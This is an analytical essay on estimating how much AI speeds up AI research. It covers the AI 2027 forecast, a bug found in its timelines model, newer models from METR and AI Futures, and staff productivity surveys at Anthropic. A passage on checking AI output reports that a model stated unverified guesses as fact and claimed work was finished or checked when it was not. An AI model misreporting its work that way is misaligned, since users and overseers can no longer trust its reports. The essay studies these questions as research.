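Even if the multiplier rises with progress, the rise may not be exponential. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume elsewhere that each *doubling* of all past research improves AI by the same factor, and doublings take longer as the total grows. On that assumption, the multiplier would rise fastest at the start of each gap. The second gap would then take 0.25 years instead of 0.30, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the gap itself.

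### The slow start takes most of the time

The first of the three gaps contains 4 of the 118 human-only years, or about 3%, but takes 47% of the calendar time. The last contains 80% of the human-only years and takes 19% of the calendar time. Progress also speeds up within each gap. In the first gap, the first two human-only years take more than twice as long as the other two.

For this reason, the huge multipliers at the end of the forecast, which are the hardest to believe, have little effect on its dates. The table shows how much longer all the forecasted progress would take if one estimate were wrong by a factor of two.

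| Change to the forecast | Months added to the original ten |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder's multiplier is 2.5, not 5 | 2.7 |
| Superhuman AI researcher's multiplier is 12.5, not 25 | 3.7 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier is 125, not 250 | 2.1 |
| Superintelligence's multiplier is 1,000, not 2,000 | 0.5 |
| First gap is 8 human-only years, not 4 | 4.8 |
| Second gap is 38 human-only years, not 19 | 3.6 |
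| Third gap is 190 human-only years, not 95 | 1.9 |

The superhuman AI researcher's multiplier matters more than the superhuman coder's because it affects two gaps. Halving the 2,000x multiplier would delay superintelligence by only about two weeks, so doubting the multiplier of 5 is a stronger objection than doubting that research could become 2,000 times faster.

Calendar time is proportional to the human-only years, H, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving every multiplier. The human-only years are at least as uncertain as the multipliers, though critics of the forecast tend to argue about the multipliers. The 80% interval for the second gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years, a 165-fold range. The 90% interval for the multiplier of 25 is narrower, from 8 to 139 in the step-by-step estimate.

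The simulation varied only the human-only years, not the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland list uncertainty about the multipliers among the things they had no time to model, so the ranges around their dates understate their uncertainty. They also give 56 years as the upper end for the second gap, which is probably a misprint for 5.6, since the formula gives about 6 and their upper date for crossing the first two gaps together is 2034.

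Other forecasters can expect a similar amount of work to take much longer. Three professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a median estimate of 11.5 human-only years for the second gap, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but their median for the actual time with AI's help was a full year. Dividing the first median by the second gives a rough average multiplier of about 12, compared with 64 in the original forecast.

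### Where the human-only years come from

The 4 human-only years for the first gap assume a fixed staff and supply of chips. To estimate them, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might still lack. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments that use no more compute than the old ones, which people could build in about 2 years. They gave a 30% chance that the new environments would take much more compute, so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and another 30% chance that the problem would require new science. They guessed about 5 years for each of these two cases. The remaining 15% is the chance that there is no gap.

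For the later gaps, they calculated how diminishing returns would slow people down. They assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done improves AI's research ability by the same factor. The improvement from a year of research then depends on how much that year adds to the existing total, and each year adds proportionally less than the one before.

They put the total at about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. Getting from there to the superhuman AI researcher takes people another 5 years, which brings the total to 15, or 1.5 times what it was. The superintelligent AI researcher is two more jumps of the same size away, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice:

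15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years

The result depends heavily on the guess of 5 years. If that step took people 10 years instead, the total would double from 10 to 20, and the next gap would roughly triple, to 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years.

The same method gives the 95 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the jump from the superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence is 1.5 times as large as the one before. With median values the formula gives about 80 years, and the simulation's median was somewhat higher.

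Forecasters often summarize diminishing returns with a number called r, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, because r determines whether each improvement in AI more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies an r of about 4. They report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2.

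This disagreement changes the second gap far more than any plausible dispute about its multipliers:

| r | Human-only years for the second gap | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 0.3 |
| 2.3 | 60 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 89 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 520 | 8 |

The comparison is rough because Davidson measures research ability in different units, and a lower r would also lengthen the first gap. But a forecaster could accept both multipliers, 25 and 250, and still expect the second gap to take years instead of months.

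The dispute is mostly about what to count as an improvement. Davidson looks mainly at how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model, then doubles the estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland would rather estimate how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new model, which they expect to give a much higher r. They acknowledge that this is harder to measure, and their own figure depends on the guess of 5 years.

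### Counting diminishing returns once

The multiplier leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so H has to include it. Forecasters can easily forget this difficulty or count it twice.

Suppose a fixed staff would need two years to make an advance if ideas stayed as easy to find as they are today, but will need four because ideas are getting harder to find. At a multiplier of 5, the advance takes four years divided by 5, or a little under ten months. Dividing two years by 5 instead gives about five months, which is too short because it leaves out diminishing returns. Starting from four years but also halving the multiplier to account for diminishing returns gives about 19 months, which is too long because it counts them twice.

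Using historical acceleration can lead to counting the difficulty of research twice. If a company's algorithms are improving twice as fast as they used to, that pace already reflects the harder problems it is now working on. Dividing four years by 2 would count that difficulty again.

When AI speeds up research, a company uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it slows back toward its old pace unless AI's help keeps growing. A forecaster who expects AI to double the speed of research and divides the remaining years of a past trend by 2 may therefore predict progress too early.

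### The error in the timelines model

The *AI 2027* team made this mistake in its timelines model, a companion forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. It measures the remaining progress in "2024-months", or months of progress at the 2024 pace, then shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

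For each day, the simulation works out the multiplier from the progress so far, averages it with 1 because AI doesn't speed up the growth of compute, and adds that much progress to the total. In the median case, the multiplier starts at about 1.1, and in Lifland's version it reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. In the more complicated version of the model, removing these speedups moved Lifland's median about four years later.

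In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist titotal tested the speedups by running the simulation backward. If the multiplier rises exponentially with progress and is 1.1 today, it must have been below 1 not long ago, which, taken literally, means that AI was slowing researchers down. The simulation's overall speed fell to about 0.6 in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that the AI tools of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. titotal calculated that for the same equation to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 today, the superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be only 1.17.

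In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that this was an error and attributed it to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speedup, which is the multiplier minus 1, and then add 1 back. The idea was that going from a 10% speedup to a 20% speedup is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. Under this rule the multiplier can't fall below 1, however far back the simulation runs.

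The correction makes a large difference in the middle of the path. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier in the published code was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The intended figure was 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. A distance of sixty 2024-months, roughly the median in the original model, takes about 31 calendar months to cover under the published method and about 39 under the corrected one. The AI Futures Project found a similar delay of nine months when it reran the full simulation.

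The same correction would hardly affect the later forecast, from the superhuman coder onward. As the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, the correction lengthens the wait from 0.40 to 0.41 years. The choice matters most when the multiplier starts close to 1, because nearly all of the growth in the speedup is still to come.

The starting figure of 1.1 also had the wrong baseline. It was the speed of research in early 2025 relative to research without AI, but the simulation applied it to months at the 2024 pace, which already included some help from AI. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the multiplier during 2024 was about 1.03 to 1.08, so research in early 2025 was less than 10% faster than in 2024. The error is small here, but it could be large in a forecast that starts when AI is already speeding up research severalfold.

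The corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 but rejected titotal's broader verdict that the model was bad, arguing that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

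To check the corrected method, six people estimated the multipliers of past models. Five were the forecasters themselves or scholars working with the project, and the sixth was another author of the original forecast. The corrected curve roughly matched their estimates. This match answers titotal's complaint that the model contradicted its makers' beliefs, but it doesn't show that the curve is right, because nobody had measured the past multipliers. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's scrutiny but considers the demand for a close match with past data excessive in several places. The multiplier had hardly any past data to match, though, and a value of 0.6 was wrong by definition.

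When AI Futures replaced the model later that month, it found that the bug accounted for half of the difference between the old and new multipliers on the way to the superhuman coder. The other half arose because even the intended method was more optimistic than the new model. The forecasters had also missed that measuring the distance in months of past progress left out diminishing returns. Lower multipliers and diminishing returns together moved the superhuman coder's forecast arrival about two years later, out of a total shift of about five years in the median case.

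## Can the multiplier be calculated instead of guessed?

The *AI 2027* forecast used multipliers as inputs. Several newer models instead calculate the multiplier from quantities the forecaster enters, such as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Forecasters still have to guess, but some of their guesses are now about quantities that people have a better chance of measuring.

### From automated tasks to a multiplier

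The simplest of these models comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026. It has eight parameters and two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

- S is the efficiency of the algorithms, and S′ is how fast it rises.
- L is human research labor, and C is compute.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated.
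- α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how strongly progress depends on labor and on compute.
- β (beta) sets how much harder improvements become as the algorithms get better.
- C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and E_hac is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly growth in effective compute leads to more automation.

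People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half of all the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much labor into each remaining one, which is why the equation divides L by 1 − f. This is Amdahl's law applied to labor. The equation assumes that no task can substitute for another and that AI does its own tasks fast enough that no one has to wait for them.

To get the progress multiplier, we compare this project with one that has the same staff, compute and algorithms but no automation, so that f is zero. Everything else cancels, which leaves:

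multiplier = (1 − f)^(−α)

METR gives a range for α instead of a single value. Labor's share of α + ζ is between 0.12 and 0.35, and the sum is between 0.8 and 1, so α is between about 0.10 and 0.35, with a midpoint near 0.21.

| Share of tasks automated | Labor per remaining task | Multiplier at α = 0.10 | At α = 0.21 | At α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 10× | 1.26 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
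| 99% | 100× | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

These multipliers are low partly because α measures the effect of having more workers, not faster ones. Under the square-root rule, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for the speed of workers would be about 0.28 for the number of workers, which is within METR's range. Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026. At the middle value of α, that gives a multiplier of 1.06 to 1.16.

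As f approaches 1, the number of tasks left to people approaches zero, so the labor available for each one grows without limit, and so does the multiplier. Full automation wouldn't make research infinitely fast, though. The formula assumes that only human labor can run short, so it stops working once people have no tasks left. The pace then depends on how fast AI does its own tasks, which the formula leaves out. The simulations avoid this problem because the logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it.

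The multiplier also rises slowly until very late. At the middle value of α, it reaches 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for the superhuman coder, only when AI does 99.95% of the tasks. Putting the two equations together shows how it depends on the AI's effective compute, E = C × S:

multiplier = (1 + (E / E_hac)^v)^α

Once AI does most of the work, each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the multiplier by just under 20% with mid-range values.

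Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and METR expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. That increase includes growth in staff and compute, so it isn't a progress multiplier. With mid-range values, growth in compute alone increases research output about a hundredfold by 2035, while raising the automated share to 99.9% increases it only about fourfold.

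For this reason, the labor exponent hardly affects the forecast date, which depends mostly on β and v, although it changes the multiplier at 99% automation from 1.6 to 5. A forecaster could therefore be right about when AI will do nearly all the research and still know little about the multiplier. Kwa wanted to test the model on past data, but there was too little automation before 2025.

### Coding, taste and experiments

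METR's model simplifies the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The larger model separates coding from research taste:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how many experiments the company completes, which depends on coding labor and experiment compute. Taste is how much the company gains from each experiment. If AI doubles throughput and makes the average experiment 1.5 times as valuable, research effort triples. For the same starting algorithms, the progress multiplier is then 3.

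Coding automation raises throughput first. In this model, unlike in METR's, AI can eventually do every coding task. But labor and compute combine through a CES function with ρ near −0.15, so additional coding helps less and less as experiment compute becomes scarce. AI also replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's average taste therefore barely changes at first, then rises much faster once AI has overtaken nearly everyone.

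AI Futures divides the forecast into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, and the second ends with an AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself toward superintelligence. The speed of the second stage depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good the AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves.

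Modeling these early speedups more carefully was the largest single reason that the forecast of full coding automation moved three to five years later. With median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder, and diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |
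| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameters updated | 1 year |

The shift is only 3.25 years when measured from the version of the old model in which the length of tasks AI can do grows at a steady exponential rate. Slower-than-expected progress on METR's coding tasks accounts for 0.6 years of the delay.

After full automation, taste becomes the main source of further acceleration. Better AI has better taste, which leads to better AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the one before, even with no more compute or coding. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity", and it happens in 38% of their simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each doubling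 took about 30% less time than the last.

### The 2026 revisions

The original AI Futures Model used METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. This made the predicted date sensitive to assumptions about how the time horizon grows. METR points out that changing one parameter, which sets whether that growth is faster than exponential, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

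The forecasters' first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), kept this method but used a new version of METR's measurements, results from newer AI models and a faster estimated trend. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Within three months, new data had reversed about half of the delay that a better forecasting model had added to Kokotajlo's estimate.

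In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to predict the milestone: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters prefer coding uplift because it is clearer how much uplift full automation would require. A simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

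The result depends heavily on the starting value. If the uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers possible, the same calculation would give 44 months.

Coding uplift is also much larger than the progress multiplier it produces. In the full model, the median uplift at the Automated Coder is 32. If that is equivalent to having 32 times as many engineers, the square-root rule gives a 5.7-fold increase in coding speed. Greenblatt's formula then gives a progress multiplier of about 2.6, even if all research labor speeds up as much as coding does.

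All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing values for the full one.

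Two other changes affect the multiplier more directly. The model now simulates the training run a company needs before it can use its better algorithms, which slows the later stages somewhat. The forecasters also stopped assuming that AI does not yet speed up research, which would mean a present multiplier of 1. That assumption had made them underestimate how fast effective compute was growing, and therefore how much of it each observed gain in capability had required. Because the simulated future did include AI's help, it reached the milestones too early.

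### After AI does all the research

Davidson and Thomas Houlden modeled only this later period, in a 2025 paper for Forethought. They assume that AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, while compute stays fixed. Their equation resembles METR's, except that the labor now comes from AI and grows in proportion to S, the quality of the software. The growth rate of software is then proportional to:

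S^(p − β)

Here p is how strongly progress depends on the number of AI workers, and β is how much harder improvements become. Progress speeds up as software improves if p is larger than β, that is, if r = p/β is above 1.

The model starts with a jump in speed when AI takes over the research. With the median values, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast, and having 30 times as many workers adds a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. The product is 15. Davidson and Houlden used their judgment to lower this to a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

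In the median case, that adjustment matters more than the feedback loop. The median r is 1.2, and r falls as software approaches its limits. With median values in the equations, progress accelerates for about eight doublings of software, which take under three months. The speedup rises from 8 to only about 9.3 before progress starts to slow, so almost all of the speedup comes from the initial jump. The feedback loop contributes much more in simulations with a higher r. Overall, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%.

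Chan and colleagues get a stronger feedback loop from a similar equation. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get an r of about 1.4, and they assume no initial jump and no limits from compute or data. In their model, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The difference comes mainly from p, not r. Chan and colleagues use a p of 1.4, which implies that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that researchers get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden use a p of only 0.3. With that value and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years instead of one and a half, assuming that improvements didn't run out first. If r is above 1, progress will accelerate, but forecasters still have to estimate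 p to know whether the acceleration would be fast enough to notice.

### When acceleration sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven colleagues, gives a more general condition, calling acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more people, compute or other outside inputs. This is different from having a high multiplier, because a company with a multiplier of 8 could be slowing down and one with a multiplier of 1.2 could be at the start of a runaway acceleration.

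Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1% once both effects are included. The paper rearranges this condition into three quantities that people could try to measure:

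return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

**Return to research** is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. The paper assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year and that research effort also triples, which makes the return 1.

**The effect of algorithms on capability** comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, and the paper assumes that algorithms ten times as efficient would raise it by the same amount. This effect is 6.5 in the units of the formula.

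The effect of capability on research effort must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see whether AI has reached this threshold, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower and may not have helped engineers at all. If staff have since become four times as productive, their productivity has grown about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, it would have had to grow nearly twelvefold over those 16 points. The true gain per point is probably below 9%, because the fourfold estimate is likely too high and labor is only one input to research. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for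 labor would lower it to about 5%.

However, the conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The paper uses an estimate of threefold a year, which covers only pre-training, but it also lists estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole development process. At 10 times a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and according to the paper, each point probably adds more now than it used to. AI probably hadn't reached the threshold by mid-2026, but it may not have been far away.

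Meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee that acceleration will last. Suppose a training process uses half its compute on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step 100 times as efficient, the whole process still needs just over half its original compute. The paper calls the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt".

Progress can also accelerate for years without meeting the condition, because compute keeps growing. In METR's model, acceleration would sustain itself only if α × v exceeded β. This never happens, because the highest value of α × v in its ranges is 0.23 and the lowest β is 0.3. The model still gives 99% automation by 2032. Revenue from better AI can also pay for more compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that this additional loop could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone couldn't.

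### What the models measure and what they assume

| Model | Inputs | Treatment of compute | What drives the result | Does acceleration sustain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's simple model | Human labor, compute, share of tasks automated | Grows on a set schedule | Speed of automation, and how quickly ideas get harder to find | No |
| AI Futures Model | Coding labor, research taste, experiment compute | Grows, but scarcity limits the gains from coding | Coding automation at first, then taste | From taste alone, in 38% of simulations |
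| Davidson and Houlden | AI labor, experiment compute | Fixed | Initial jump in speed, and r | At least at first, in about 60% of cases |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Human labor, AI capability, compute for experiments and for running AI | Fixed in the main calculation | How much better AI raises research effort | Probably not yet |

The best data are on growth in compute and staff, and on how benchmark scores relate to training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also based on data, but they differ enough to change the conclusions.

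Estimates of the returns to research combine some data with a good deal of judgment. Davidson and Houlden start with r at 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate of how many times the efficiency of computer vision doubled for each doubling of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute won't grow, to 1.7 because researchers won't have larger machines to find new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns may worsen with time. Each adjustment is sensible, but the result depends more on which ones are included than on the original measurement.

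More direct estimates are also uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues cite include values of r below 1. The underlying study measured research labor by counting people who published papers, which misses work inside companies that don't publish. It also used data from years when compute was growing quickly. Some algorithms help only at large scale, so researchers with a fixed supply of compute might get lower returns.

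Other parameters are mostly judgment. Kwa describes METR's ranges as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. AI Futures has data on the time horizon, but has to guess how long it must be before AI can do all the coding. To estimate how quickly AI's taste improves, it looked at how fast AI had passed through the human range in other skills. Direct tests of taste, such as *TasteVal*, have begun to replace that comparison.

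The largest gap in the data is the effect of better AI on research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests estimating it by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. A 2023 study implies 0.15 to 0.3 for the second factor. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. Even the 9% estimate would imply a share of about 30–60%, so either the fourfold productivity gain is too high or the 2023 figures are out of date. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI grew 100-fold in six months, but it has not reported the share itself. The paper found no published figure for any company's share.

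## What can staff surveys tell us about the multiplier?

The easiest way to learn how much AI raises research effort is to ask the people who do the research. They know all the parts of their jobs, including those that leave no record, and they can describe models that nobody outside the company has used. But they have to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, which they can only imagine. Most surveys also ask about productivity uplift, so someone still has to convert the answers into a progress multiplier.

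### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it, a gain that Anthropic described as two to three times that of a year earlier. The company's surveys on later models produced higher figures:

| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Answers |
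|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | Productivity gain from Claude | 50%, or 1.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | Productivity gain from the model | 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | Productivity compared with no AI at all | About 4× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, by April 2026 | 18 | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | 1 thought it already could, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

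The fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll, according to METR (2026). Anthropic reported it as a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers), which reduces the effect of a few huge answers. The Decoder reports that the median was also 4. A geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary mean, so the change in averaging method can't explain the rise from 2.5 to 4. Differences in who answered or how the question was worded could explain some of it.

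Anthropic's system cards for its next frontier models discuss AI research but give no new survey figure. Anthropic still collects "direct productivity estimates" but publishes little about them for competitive reasons. In June 2026 it wrote that AI's help was "well short" of a sustained doubling of overall progress, and in July it wrote only "short". In its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

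Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an outside assessment by METR. METR expected the new model to raise productivity more than Mythos Preview had, but suspected that the original fourfold estimate was too high.

### Why staff may overestimate their gains

**Vague questions** probably inflate the answers. "How much more productive are you?" could refer to how fast people finish their tasks or how much their work is worth. METR asked about both when it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times.

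If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and the gap between speed and value was the same for them as for METR's respondents, their fourfold gain in speed would be a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value. This correction is rough because METR's respondents had different jobs and used different models.

Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem. METR asked people how many months they would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have to hire. The second answer should be higher, because colleagues get in each other's way, but METR saw no clear sign that it was. Many people may have a general impression of AI's usefulness and give roughly the same number to any question about it.

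**Work that nobody would have done without AI**, METR's "Cadillac tasks", also inflates estimates of speed. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

If the website is worth no more than what else the person could have done in those four hours, AI has added no value. Anthropic's 2025 survey found that 27% of what staff did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Some of that work may have been very useful, but its value depends little on how long it would have taken by hand.

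**Forgetting how work went before** can bias answers in either direction. People who forget the hours they used to spend stuck on a bug will underestimate how much time AI saves them. Others may overestimate it because they are out of practice and imagine how slowly they would work without AI today. One Anthropic employee quoted by The Decoder hadn't personally written any code for about five months.

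Memory also affects estimates of growth. Anthropic's August 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff what share of their work had involved AI a year earlier. Staff who underestimated that share would make the increase look too large, even if they reported their current share accurately.

Keen AI users are more likely to answer surveys, which raises the average reported gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey. Respondents who used AI more, had more experience with it, or used coding agents reported larger gains. Anthropic's survey on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately asked heavy users, who reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. Those figures may be right for heavy users but too high for the company as a whole.

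METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group in its survey. METR thinks the most likely reason is that they knew about its earlier research on overestimates and lowered their answers accordingly. They may also have lowered them too much, or AI may help less with their work.

People overestimate the speedup if they leave out **time spent checking AI's output**. Suppose a task would take four hours by hand, and a person using AI gets a result in half an hour, then spends an hour checking it. The speedup is eightfold if they count only the first half hour, but about 2.7-fold if they include the checking.

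Anthropic's system cards show how much checking the models can require. One employee caught four errors in a technical tutorial from Mythos Preview, and kept finding errors after twice asking the model to check its facts. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Colleagues may discover such mistakes weeks later, and the time they spend fixing them won't appear in the original user's survey estimate.

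**Small samples** make the result less reliable without pushing it in a particular direction. If only one of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 reported the gain of 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%. A larger survey reduces this kind of error but not the others. If most people overestimate their gains, the mean will be too high even with 1,000 respondents.

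### Checking the answers against the work

In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. Current models are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect now, but people may still find it hard to judge their own speed.

METR (2026) considers the speedup estimate from its later trial likely to be too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed tasks on which AI probably helps most. Trials like this one now tend to underestimate AI's help, while surveys tend to overestimate it, so the true speedup may lie between their estimates.

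The respondents' work also gives reason to doubt their estimates. METR reviewed seven survey responses that reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of these people and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In a third case, METR thought AI agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work, but suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

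In the first weeks after Anthropic staff got access to Mythos Preview, several claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that people underestimated.

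### Questions that push the answers down

Surveys about whether AI could replace a researcher have different biases. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on its 16-person survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, but finds that the survey isn't enough to show it.

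The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as people who put it at 49%.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The table with the key question described the abilities of a replacement researcher as ones "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

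Five of the 16 people initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the people who had given low answers. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to counting that missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

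METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and these gave it no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even so, clarifying only the high answers can lower the total but can't raise it.

The survey on Mythos Preview, which had no follow-up, shows how much following up matters. Of the 18 respondents, 5 (28%) thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or had a 50% chance of doing so within three months, compared with 31% in the initial answers about Opus 4.6. The questions may have differed slightly, but the survey didn't detect a difference between the models, even though Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would have lowered the numbers again.

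We would learn little about the multiplier even from an accurate answer about replacement. METR notes that AI could greatly speed up progress by running every experiment while people still choose the direction, much as Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder does. Anthropic considers dramatic acceleration without broad replacement unlikely, because so many talented people and so much compute already go into improving its models. It would expect to notice if a model had a narrow skill powerful enough to cause such acceleration without broad replacement.

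### How much of the fourfold gain was real?

Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was giving Anthropic's staff a fourfold serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that the multiplier was about 1.55, and expected well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail to put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

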